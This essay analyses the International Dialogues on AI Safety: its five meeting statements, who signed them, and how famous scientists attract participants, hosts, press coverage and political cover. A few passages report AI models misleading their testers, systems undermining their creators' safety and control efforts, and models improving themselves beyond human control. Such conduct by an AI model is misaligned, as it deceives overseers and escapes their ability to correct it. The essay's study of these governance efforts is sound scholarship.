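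On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but did not name them. As a host, FAR.AI had good reason to describe its guests as enthusiastic, so the safest reading is that the officials attended, listened and did not object.

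The third meeting, in Venice, dealt with enforcement. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), another FAR.AI account, dates it to 6–8 September, while accounts from the other organisers and the press give 5–8 September. The participants proposed that each state set up an authority to detect and respond to AI accidents, and that an international body link these authorities. Before release, developers of the most capable models would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that a design is safe, strong enough to convince other scientists. Engineers in other dangerous industries already write safety cases. The participants also proposed research into ways of checking whether developers, and eventually other states, were telling the truth about their systems.

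The Venice signatories asked for global funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide AI research and development, but set no fixed figure. They also wanted governments to treat AI safety as a field for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. This gave officials in both capitals a way to support the idea without conceding anything in the technology race.

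Later in the programme, the scientists met policymakers and former heads of state, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. No accounts describe a session there with Chinese officials. The billionaire Nicolas Berggruen owned the venue. His institute co-hosted the meeting, and its president, Dawn Nakagawa, signed the statement.

The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception by AI models. By then researchers had published experiments in which models misled the people testing them. According to the signatories, some systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts". They asked governments to make developers test their models before and after release, and they called for red lines that an international body could help to verify. They also wanted developers to design systems to be safe from the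 start instead of adding safeguards afterwards. Yao heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, one of the co-hosts.

IDAIS reports that the scientists then took the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes a meeting that may have been part of the same programme. Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of China's most senior politicians, received Geoffrey Hinton and other experts on 24 July, during the dialogue. The city did not mention IDAIS and presented them as guests of the World AI Conference, a large annual trade and policy event that opened two days later, though some of them could have been there for both.

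The fifth meeting, in London, shifted focus from AI systems escaping control to people misusing them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted it. The initiative's director, Robert Trager, had signed the three previous statements. The participants warned that within a year, criminals or terrorists with very few resources would be able to launch some cyberattacks that previously only states could carry out. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

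The full text appears in English and Chinese in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The text makes the most practical requests of the five. It asks governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger tests and a delayed release, and to write these into "a legal compact" instead of relying on promises alone. It also asks that network defenders get early access to powerful models, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them, and that states require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. The signatories placed a particular responsibility on the United States and China. The two versions differ in places. The English mentions trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the official Chinese translation mentions hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

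Criminal hacking and home-made pathogens threaten both governments from outside, and each can act on them without accusing the other. That may explain the choice of subject. A red line on self-improving systems, by contrast, would limit what the two countries' own companies can build. Neither Tsinghua account of the London meeting mentions a session with officials.

### Who signed the statements

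The first four statements carry 107 signatures from 58 people. The table below counts them by kind, using CHAI's list for Oxford and IDAIS's lists for the others. The IDAIS list for Venice has 31 names and omits Zhang, who co-convened the meeting, but the table includes him because the organisers elsewhere mark him as a signatory. For Beijing, the newsletter AI Safety in China also gives a total of 24.

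| Kind of signatory | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing laureates | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Other scientists | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Governance and policy specialists | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Former or serving officials | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Company staff and investors | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI staff | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Not classified | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
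| **Total** | **19** | **24** | **32** | **32** |

Some people fit two groups. The table lists Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and chief scientist of the AI company Zhipu, as company staff. It lists Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, as a former official because he sat on California's supreme court. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who once worked in the White House, is listed as a scientist. Sorting them differently would move a few names between rows but would not change the laureates' row.

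About one signature in ten belongs to a Turing laureate. The share was lowest in Venice and Shanghai, at three names out of 32, yet the organisers named two of the laureates in the headline of their Shanghai announcement, "Hinton, Yao, and Global AI Scientists". The headline omitted Bengio, the third laureate on that list and a founder of the series.

The scientists' share of the list has also shrunk. Laureates and other scientists made up 13 of the 19 signatories at Oxford, or about two-thirds, but 13 of the 32 in Shanghai, or about two-fifths. The number of scientists hardly changed from one meeting to the next, and the growth came from people who work on policy, such as Xue Lan, who runs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The organisers seem to have realised early that a text about treaties and inspections needed experts in those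 subjects.

Seven people signed all four statements. Four are the founders, and two, Heide and Gleave, come from the organisations that ran the meetings. The seventh is Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who moved from Toronto to Johns Hopkins University during the series. Hinton has signed three, starting with the Beijing statement.

Signatories from Chinese institutions made up a larger share at the meetings held in China. At Oxford, four of the 19 signatories worked at institutions in China. In Beijing 13 of 24 did, and only three of the others were professors at American universities: Russell, his Berkeley colleague Dawn Song and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. The Chinese share fell to 12 of 32 in Venice and rose to 15 of 32 in Shanghai. Several Chinese company heads signed only at the meetings in China, including Zhang Peng of Zhipu, who signed in Beijing, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of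 StepFun, who signed in Shanghai.

Few signatories on the American side work for companies that build the most advanced models, as the Cold War comparison would lead one to expect. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai. No one on the four lists gives OpenAI, Google or Meta as an employer.

Few signatories held public office when they signed, and none was a serving official of the American or Chinese government. On the Chinese side, the closest to being officials are Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai and work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice, and Karine Perset of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, signed at Oxford. Both presumably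 signed as individuals, which keeps the meetings within Track II. The best-connected former official is Fu Ying, once China's vice foreign minister, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

### Who was in the room

At least four of the 32 signatories from the Venice meeting took part remotely. Hinton was one of them, according to the New York Times report. FAR.AI's account says he joined forces with the other participants "during the event", which is consistent with remote attendance. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) names three prominent Chinese participants who were also remote, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who sat on a United Nations advisory body on AI. Fu, the participant with the most experience of Chinese diplomacy, therefore missed the dinner conversations between the scientists and former heads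 of state.

It is unclear whether Hinton travelled to Beijing in March 2024. He signed the statement, and FAR.AI lists him among those who worked on it "during the event", but it used the same words about the Venice meeting, which he did not attend in person. The organisers' accounts do not show that he was in Beijing, so he is better described as a signatory of the statement than as a guest at the meeting.

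The evidence of who attended in person is clearer for Shanghai. Gu's article in the Chinese newspaper Huanqiu, *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (2025), marks Bengio as a remote participant and lists Hinton without that note. The city's photograph of Hinton with Chen Jining on 24 July confirms that he had come to Shanghai. A report on Secrss, a Chinese information security site, lists both men among four Turing laureates at a session on 26 July, but that session was part of the World AI Conference, and the report does not distinguish in-person from remote participants.

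Two Turing laureates attended in person in Venice and two in Shanghai, although the lists show three for each. At least two attended in London, where the group photograph shows Bengio and Yao with the other founders. Yao convened the series, signed every statement, and was present in person according to every account that separates remote from in-person attendance.

Some participants did not sign. Tsinghua AIR reports that more than 20 experts attended the Ditchley Park meeting and that only some of them signed. In Shanghai, the organisers named Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent participants. His laboratory co-hosted the meeting and two of its researchers signed, but his name is not on the list of signatories. The organisers did not explain why, and he may simply have been cautious, as a director, about signing policy texts. Outside accounts are not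 reliable on the numbers. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* reports that Hinton signed in Shanghai with "20 other experts", but the list has 31 other names.

Other signatories probably had little part in writing the text. In Venice the scientists drafted the statement in the first half of the meeting, then presented it to the policy experts who joined them. Those experts included Robinson, Cuéllar and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards, and all three signed. For them it was much like signing an open letter, except that they could first question the drafters in person.

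## How a famous name brings in participants, hosts and press

A convenor who first invites an eminent scientist hopes that the scientist's acceptance will attract others. If the scientist accepts, the convenor says so in the next round of invitations. Recipients know that the scientist has a reputation to lose and has presumably asked some questions before agreeing, so some of them accept too. An institute with a suitable building, or a foundation with money, can then decide whether to support the meeting by looking at a guest list instead of a proposal. When the participants publish a statement, journalists can cite names that readers may recognise.

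### Invitees who wait for one another

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled decisions whose risks and benefits depend on how many other people have already made them. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, where the police are less likely to catch any one person in a large crowd, but he also meant the model to cover strikes, voting and walking out of boring lectures. An invitation to a politically delicate meeting fits the model well, because a researcher who goes with ten respected colleagues is harder to single out than one who goes alone.

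Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 then joins in, and the others follow one by one until all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with a single rioter, although the two crowds are almost identical.

The same arithmetic applies to a guest list. In an invented example, ten invitees will accept only once 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 recognised peers, respectively, have accepted. All ten would be happy to attend a full meeting, but none will accept first, so nobody comes. If one anchor guest accepts unconditionally, the two invitees who need only one peer follow, making three. That is enough for the two who need two peers and the one who needs three, which brings the total to six. Three more then accept, followed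 by the last two.

Suppose the two invitees who needed to see only one acceptance before agreeing to attend now need to see two. One famous scientist's acceptance then attracts nobody else, but if two famous scientists accept, all the other invitees follow.

| Invitees' thresholds | Anchors | People committed after each round, including anchors | Invitees who come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
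| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 1, 3, 6, 9, 11 | 10 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2 | 2, 6, 10, 12 | 10 |

Low turnout at a meeting does not show that scientists have no interest in the subject, though the convenor would probably conclude that it does. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". For the same reason, high turnout is poor evidence that the guests were eager to come.

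Whether a riot spreads also depends on chance. Granovetter calculated the outcomes for crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. In about half of them, either nobody riots or only one person does, because the crowd lacks somebody with threshold 0 or 1. A convenor can avoid that risk by recruiting the missing person in advance.

So far, anyone who commits unconditionally will do, famous or not, provided the invitees count that person as a peer. But invitees from two countries and several disciplines have few acquaintances in common, and a Turing laureate is one of the few people all of them will recognise. A laureate may also carry more weight than an ordinary peer. Granovetter allowed for such differences, using friends as his example. Suppose someone will riot only when half the crowd does. If he sees 48 rioters out of 100, he stays out. But if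 he counts friends twice, and 15 of the rioters are among his 20 friends in the square, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120 and joins in. By the same reasoning, one anchor is enough after all if the cautious invitees in the third row count a laureate as two ordinary peers.

Nationality probably matters most in how much an invitee is swayed by another scientist's acceptance. A Chinese professor wondering whether it is safe to attend learns little from an American's acceptance, because the American answers to a different government. If invitees count only acceptances from their own country, and nobody will go first, two famous scientists from one country will attract nobody from the other. IDAIS had two founders on each side, which would be enough to persuade the most willing invitee on each side even if that person wanted to see two colleagues from home commit.

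An anchor cannot make up for every weakness in a guest list. Suppose ten invitees will come only once 1, 1, 2, 2, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 others have accepted. One anchor brings in the first four, which makes five acceptances, but each of the remaining six needs at least seven. Some invitees will never come, perhaps because an employer forbids it. Nobody on the first four IDAIS lists worked for OpenAI, Google or Meta. It may be that no name was famous enough to bring them, or that the organisers did not ask.

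The anchor also matters less once the others have accepted. In the second row of the table, if the anchor dropped out at the end, each invitee would still see nine others, more than the most cautious of them needs. That may be why Hinton joining the Venice meeting by video did little harm. An anchor who withdrew for political reasons would do more damage, since the withdrawal might raise everyone else's threshold.

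In theory, there is a simpler way to get invitees to commit. The convenor could privately ask each one, "Would you come if these others did?", and confirm the meeting once enough say yes, so nobody has to commit first. But invitees must trust the convenor with their answers, and a small, unknown non-profit may need a famous scientist to earn that trust.

### The Matthew effect and the Nobel laureate's manuscript

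The idea that a known name attracts more than its share of credit comes from *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), by the American sociologist Robert Merton. He named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Merton relied heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the early 1960s. The laureates told her that eminent scientists get far more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. They benefited from this themselves, so they had no reason to resent it. Merton also thought that an established scientist's name makes a contribution more visible, and this part of the theory matters most to a convenor who wants attention.

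Twenty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, Merton repeated that Zuckerman should have been a co-author of the first paper. He also described two papers that the geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist John Hubby wrote together and published back to back. Scientists cited the paper with Lewontin as senior author about 525 times and the one with Hubby as senior author about 310 times. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the difference to Lewontin's existing reputation among the geneticists who read the papers. However, one paper described a method and the other its results, so the difference in content may also have contributed.

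*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of an author's name by keeping a finance manuscript the same and changing only the name. Two of the study's authors, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, wrote the manuscript. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same university and had 42 citations. They had not posted or presented the paper anywhere, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Some invitations named Smith as corresponding author, some named Inoua, and most named nobody.

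Among those who replied, the laureate's name raised the acceptance rate from 30.7% with no name to 38.5%. Inoua's name made no significant difference.

For the second part of the experiment, the team looked only at reviewers whose invitation had named no author, so that nobody had agreed to review the paper because of who wrote it. These reviewers received a manuscript that showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither, and the team compared their 313 reports.

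| Name shown | Accepted the invitation | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 28.5% | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 30.7% | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 38.5% | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name gave the paper a more favorable final verdict and rated it higher on each of six specific questions, including whether the data supported its conclusions. Huber and colleagues, who published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compare this to the halo effect in psychology, in which people who admire one quality in someone assume that the person's other qualities are good too.

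The table's second column is more relevant to a convenor. The experimenters asked busy researchers to give up time for something they had not yet seen, and more of them agreed when a famous name was attached. Researchers with more citations were less likely to accept overall, but Smith's name had a greater effect on them, perhaps because they were more likely to recognise it. That is encouraging for a convenor who hopes to use one eminent scientist to attract others. But the effect was modest, and about three in five of those who replied declined to review a Nobel laureate's paper.

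### Later studies

The experiment used one manuscript, one laureate and one journal. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) cautions that nobody yet knows whether such a large effect will appear in real editorial decisions, where more is at stake. Huber's reviewers were assessing a real submission, but they knew they were taking part in a study of peer review.

Earlier evidence from computer science is similar. In a randomised trial at a 2017 data-mining conference, reviewers who could see authors' names favoured famous authors and those from top institutions. *The role of author identities in peer review* calls the trial perhaps the best-known experiment of its kind in the field, and notes that other researchers have raised concerns about its design.

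Bengio and LeCun founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. Its reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, but they can often find out if it is already online. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 18,000 ICLR submissions according to whether they were online before reviewing began. Authors from prestigious institutions received higher ratings in both groups, perhaps because they wrote better papers. Their advantage was slightly larger when reviewers could identify them, by 0.06 to 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, mostly among papers close to the line between acceptance and rejection.

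*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined 10,416 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025, for which the area chair, a senior reviewer, had to make the final decision. At equal scores, papers without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. The gap was 3.4 points when an online version had revealed the authors and 0.2 points when it had not.

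These effects are much smaller than Huber's, but the studies are not strict replications. They measure the prestige of an institution, which is much weaker than that of a Nobel Prize, and many reviewers of a paper posted online will never have seen the online version. *The present and future of peer review* describes such biases as "highly sensitive to context", which these results support. A famous name probably helps most when the decision is close, as it will be for many invitees.

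Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the chairs had unfairly held less prestigious authors to a higher standard. If they had, those authors' papers should have gone on to do better than prestigious authors' papers, among both accepted and rejected submissions. The researchers ran 27 tests, on measures such as citations and where rejected papers eventually appeared, and found no evidence of a higher standard. One explanation is that the chairs used prestige as a fairly accurate guide to quality. An invitee may also be reasonable to take a laureate's acceptance as a sign that a dialogue is serious, provided the laureate has looked into it.

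### Reviewers are not officials

None of these experiments involved government officials, so an organiser who wants to persuade a ministry should not expect Huber's numbers to hold there. A reviewer gives an opinion anonymously and loses nothing by being generous, but an official who adopts a scientist's proposal has to defend it to a minister and to the companies it affects, some of which employ experts who disagree.

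Smith's prize was also relevant to the manuscript. He was an economist and the paper was about finance, so reviewers had some reason to expect him to be right. The closest equivalent for Bengio would be a paper on neural networks. Some claims in the dialogue statements are of that kind. According to the Venice text, testing gives only a coarse understanding of what a model can do, and Bengio and Hinton are as well placed as anyone to judge whether this is true. The same text suggests that states might make access to their markets conditional on meeting global safety standards. Judging that proposal requires knowledge of trade law and retaliation, which research on learning algorithms doesn't provide. Some readers may still defer to the scientists on such questions, but Huber and colleagues did not test whether they do, and other readers may resent the use of a scientist's reputation outside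 their field.

Prestige may help earlier, when somebody decides whether to read the document at all. In an October 2024 commentary, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign policy institute, argued that Western and Chinese understanding of AI risks was converging. Part of its evidence was that leading scientists, "including Turing Award winners in the West and China", had signed consensus statements. A government reader who knew nothing about IDAIS could understand why that was notable. But the institute already had a connection to the dialogues, because its president, Cuéllar, had signed the Venice statement the month before. The commentary is evidence that the prize is useful shorthand for people who write about policy, but not that it led any official to act differently.

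### Hosts and funders

Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, wrote that commercial and national security pressures had put AI development in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious". He thought only disinterested scientists with "the gravitas of knowing the technology from the inside" had a chance of correcting this, and he listed the three Turing laureates first among the participants. His essay appeared after the meeting, and he does not say in it how the institute decided to host, but it is what one would expect if the scientists' eminence had helped.

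At other meetings the founders' own institutions were the hosts, as Russell's centre was in Oxford and Yao's institute was in Shanghai. Because the famous scientist was in charge, neither institution needed an outsider's reputation to persuade it to host. A convenor choosing between two laureates might therefore do better with the one who runs an institute, even if the other is better known.

There is less evidence on whether famous names bring in money. Hultgren, Patras and Hicks (2024), in *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications*, studied an American foundation that supports young scientists. From the 2021 awards onwards, the foundation asked applicants to leave their names and institutions out of their first proposals. Applicants from prestigious institutions had less of an advantage than in the previous four years, which suggests that reviewers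 had been giving some weight to where people worked. Foundations may do something similar when they consider funding a dialogue. The Packard Foundation's listed grants, however, came after at least three meetings, so it could judge the dialogue's record as well as the names involved.

### Whom the press named

The organisers put the laureates first when they announced their results. FAR.AI's release on the Beijing statement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, opens by introducing Bengio, Yao and Hinton as Turing Award winners. Its release on Venice, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, lists the same three first, followed by two governance experts, Xue Lan and Hadfield.

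The Financial Times covered the Beijing statement in an article that Today in the Markets reposted as *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks*, and Silicon UK ran a similar account. The New York Times covered the Venice statement in an article that Portside reposted, and the technology site Futurism covered it in Al-Sibai's *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*.

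| Article | Statement | Participants named | Turing Award mentioned for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times (Today in the Markets) | Beijing, 24 signatories | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Yao | Hinton, Bengio |
| Silicon UK | Beijing, 24 signatories | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Yao, Toby Ord | Hinton, Bengio |
| New York Times (Portside) | Venice, 32 signatories | Bengio, Yao, Hinton, Hadfield, Fu Ying, Robinson, Nakagawa; Russell and Zhang in a photo caption | Bengio, Yao, Hinton |
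| Al-Sibai | Venice, 32 signatories | Hinton, Zhang, Robinson, Yao | Yao |

The Beijing coverage was the narrower of the two. More than half of the signatories worked at Chinese institutions, but both articles named only one of these signatories, Yao. Both described him as one of China's leading computer scientists. Neither mentioned that he too had won the Turing Award, although an international prize ought to be most useful for introducing a Chinese scientist to Western readers.

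In its Venice article the Times credited all three laureates and also named a diplomat and a former president, but it quoted Hadfield, a legal scholar, at greatest length. If models began to improve themselves without human control, she asked, "who are you going to call?" Hadfield, a specialist in governance, explained what the statement was for, though the famous names may have given the reporter a reason to write about it.

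Al-Sibai called the participants "luminaries" and placed Hinton at the "Turing Institute", a British research body, apparently confusing it with the Turing Award, which he had won. The organisers list him in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* as an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. Al-Sibai did not mention Bengio, who had convened the meeting. Despite the participants' fame, she also criticised the statement as rather vague about what the risks were.

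None of the four headlines contains a person's name. The two on Beijing emphasise that Chinese and Western researchers agreed, and the two on Venice refer to "pioneers" or "leading" scientists. The Times noted that Chinese and Western scientists could rarely meet, and the Financial Times treated the presence of Chinese officials in Beijing as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". Reporters could have made both points about a meeting without laureates. At least two laureates signed every IDAIS statement, so the series cannot show how much coverage it would have received without them.

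Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, a month after the Venice meeting. Pandaily put his name in its headline about the next meeting, in Shanghai.

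## Political cover at home

Publicity attracts participants and readers to a dialogue, but it also shows people at home who has been talking to the other side. This exposes participants to accusations of helping a rival, leaking know-how and conducting diplomacy without permission, and some scientists decline to take part for fear of them. Guest and colleagues warn that the damage may extend beyond individual participants if outsiders come to see the dialogue itself as tainted.

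Some of these accusations have a basis in law. In the United States, the Logan Act of 1799 forbids private citizens to negotiate with a foreign government over its disputes with the United States unless they have official authority. Prosecutors have brought charges under it only twice, in 1803 and 1852, and never won a conviction, but politicians still invoke it against private visits they dislike. In July 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover any documents or data related to national security, a phrase that officials can interpret broadly. Guest and colleagues advise facilitators to make clear that everyone speaks only for themselves, and to keep the conversation on AI rather than wider relations between the countries.

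They thought the danger of leaks was easy to overstate, because a researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference. They still suggested that organisers consider leaving out people who work directly on the most powerful systems, unless those people add a lot to the discussion. Inviting eminent scientists late in their careers often fits this advice. Yao does not build AI systems, and Hinton has not worked at Google since 2023, so any secrets he knows are becoming outdated.

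Researchers on both sides are nervous even about ordinary academic contact. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, says colleagues worry about whether to give a talk at a Chinese university. An anonymous professor at an American public university is very careful with Chinese counterparts, although the research is public, because "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side."

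### How one person's standing could protect others

A junior participant can answer a suspicious dean by naming the academician or laureate who invited her. The dean then has to decide whether to question that person's judgement as well. Anyone who wants to object publicly will probably start with the convenors, whose names are on the announcement. The convenors are best able to bear this scrutiny because they have secure jobs, influential friends and less to lose.

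This protection works only if the person objecting respects the senior figure. It also depends on what the junior participant stands to lose, since a laureate's reputation may satisfy a dean but won't necessarily help with a visa application.

Scientists seldom say publicly why they felt safe enough to attend, because admitting that they needed protection would suggest they were doing something improper. The argument that they had political cover therefore rests mostly on inference from their honours and from how the authorities treated them afterwards.

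One public exchange comes close to showing political cover being used. On 30 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a meeting on Capitol Hill about the existential risks of AI. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), published by Xue Lan's institute, I-AIIG, lists Xue and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk, among the speakers. Zeng Yi also spoke. In a transcript from Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, a questioner asks whether Hinton is exaggerating when he puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and whether Yao is exaggerating when he talks of "existential risks".

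Zeng replied, "I should agree", and added that nobody yet had scientific evidence or a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. The question had allowed him to endorse a warning that China's most honoured computer scientist had already given. But Zeng did not need Yao to go first. He had already told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) recounts. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence.)

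### Andrew Yao and the Chinese state

Yao grew up in Taiwan, moved to the United States in 1967, and spent more than three decades there before joining Tsinghua. In February 2017, the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced in *Nobel laureate, Turing Award Winner Become Chinese Citizens* (2017) that he and the physicist Chen Ning Yang had given up their foreign citizenship. Both had been foreign members of the academy and joined its 754 full academicians. Zhang Zhihao reported in China Daily, in *Leading scientists enlisted by academy* (2017), that they were the first overseas scientists to renounce American citizenship for this purpose.

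This history makes it hard for a Chinese critic to accuse Yao of serving the United States. But according to *Yang Zhenning courts controversy*, online commenters attacked Yang over the same announcement, accusing him of "returning home for the pension" and of helping his heirs avoid American inheritance tax.

The clearest sign of official favour was Xi Jinping's letter to Yao, dated 11 June 2024. Yao had written to Xi about his twenty years of teaching and research at Tsinghua and his determination to contribute to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", Xi's slogan for national revival. Xi replied that "you have transformed your love for the country into actions to serve it", in the translation given by Ling in *Xi acclaims AI expert Andrew Yao who renounced US citizenship after return*. *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024),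 from the state news agency Xinhua, adds that Xi hoped Yao would help China achieve "high-level self-reliance and strength in science and technology".

Many people besides the recipient read a reply like this. Eight days after it was sent, Party staff at a college of Nanjing Medical University circulated the full text as study material for a meeting of the college's managers. An official anywhere in China who later received a complaint about Yao would probably know, or could quickly discover, that the country's leader had praised his patriotism.

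In his letter, Xi praises Yao for training scientists and asks him to train more. Neither the letter nor Xinhua's summary of what Yao had written mentions AI safety. Yao had already signed the Oxford and Beijing statements, so his warnings had evidently not disqualified him from the honour, but the letter does not show that Xi endorsed them.

### What the honours allow Yao to say

On 4 July 2024, just over three weeks after the date of Xi's letter, Yao spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech and counts Yao among the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risks. In 2025 Yao warned that sufficiently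 intelligent models "will deceive people".

These are blunt things to say at a conference where the government promotes its AI industry. Yao's honours probably made them easier to say, since a listener who thought them alarmist would hesitate to call him ignorant or disloyal, but he has not given this explanation himself. Chinese scientists with less standing have said much the same, which suggests that the authorities tolerate the subject from others too.

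Official language has since moved closer to Yao's. Chinese policy documents have long called for AI to be "controllable", but as a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* explains, the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Scientists worried about AI escaping human control could therefore use a term that officials already approved of. At the 2026 conference in Shanghai, Xi spoke of "loss of control". The contributor thinks he probably meant AI systems running out of control. A junior researcher who wants to discuss that risk can now quote Xi, which gives more protection than a laureate's support.

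### What the honours may prevent him from saying

After receiving the letter, Yao told Global Times that it had made "the weight of responsibility on my shoulders even heavier". He may have meant only that he would work harder. Still, a scientist who has publicly promised to help with national rejuvenation would find it awkward to support American controls on chip exports to China, or to criticise Chinese military or police use of AI. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents in China are generally Party officials, and that they keep research in line with national objectives. A state can also withdraw its favour from a scientist it has honoured, as the Soviet Union did when it exiled Sakharov.

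Yao can accept limits on Chinese developers as long as they apply to everyone, as the red lines in the Beijing statement do. He also presents safety as an opportunity for China. In Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he combines his warning with praise for Shanghai, which he thinks could become one of the world's most important centres for governing AI safety. He may believe this, but it is also an argument that a city government would probably welcome. His public statements don't show whether he avoids other subjects out of caution, conviction or lack of interest.

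The honours that protect Yao in Beijing can make him look suspicious in Washington. A July 2026 commentary on Yam News, a Taiwanese site, calls him the "academic strategic helmsman" of Chinese AI and argues that his teaching has made China less dependent on American universities for talent. It adds that all three founders of Megvii, a Chinese AI company on an American sanctions list, came from his undergraduate course. An American politician could therefore describe Yao as someone who is helping China win, and could quote Xi's letter as proof. As a result, a dinner with Yao may give a Chinese lecturer political protection but expose an American one to political criticism.

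### Zhang Ya-Qin

Zhang's standing comes from industry. Chinese executives would find it hard to dismiss a former president of Baidu as a professor who has never shipped a product. His background should help most against the complaint that safety rules will hurt industry.

An accusation of leaking know-how would be more plausible against Zhang than against Yao, because Zhang has held senior posts at both an American and a Chinese technology company. His ties to the Chinese state also look weaker, since he is only a foreign member of his academy, as Yao was until he changed his citizenship. Zhang's experience in both countries makes him well suited to convening the dialogues while relations are tolerable, but if relations got much worse, officials on either side could hold that experience against him. These are inferences from his career, and the accounts of IDAIS don't show that anyone has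 tried to stop him from taking part.

Tsinghua publicises the dialogues, which is firmer evidence that taking part is acceptable there. But the news items come mostly from the institutes that Yao, Zhang and Xue head, so they show that the university allows its eminent professors to advertise their participation. A lecturer at a provincial university might not be allowed to do the same.

### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

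Hinton had worked part-time for Google since 2013, when the company bought a start-up he had founded with two students. He resigned in the spring of 2023, aged 75. When press coverage suggested he wanted to criticise the company, he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had acted very responsibly.

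Hinton is one of the few participants who have explained what made it possible for them to speak. He said he was free to do so because he no longer had to think about an employer. He was talking about his warnings on AI in general, not about China, but the same reason probably applies to the dialogues. He signed his first IDAIS statement ten months later. If he had still been a Google vice-president, he would have had to consider how the company's lawyers and government customers might react.

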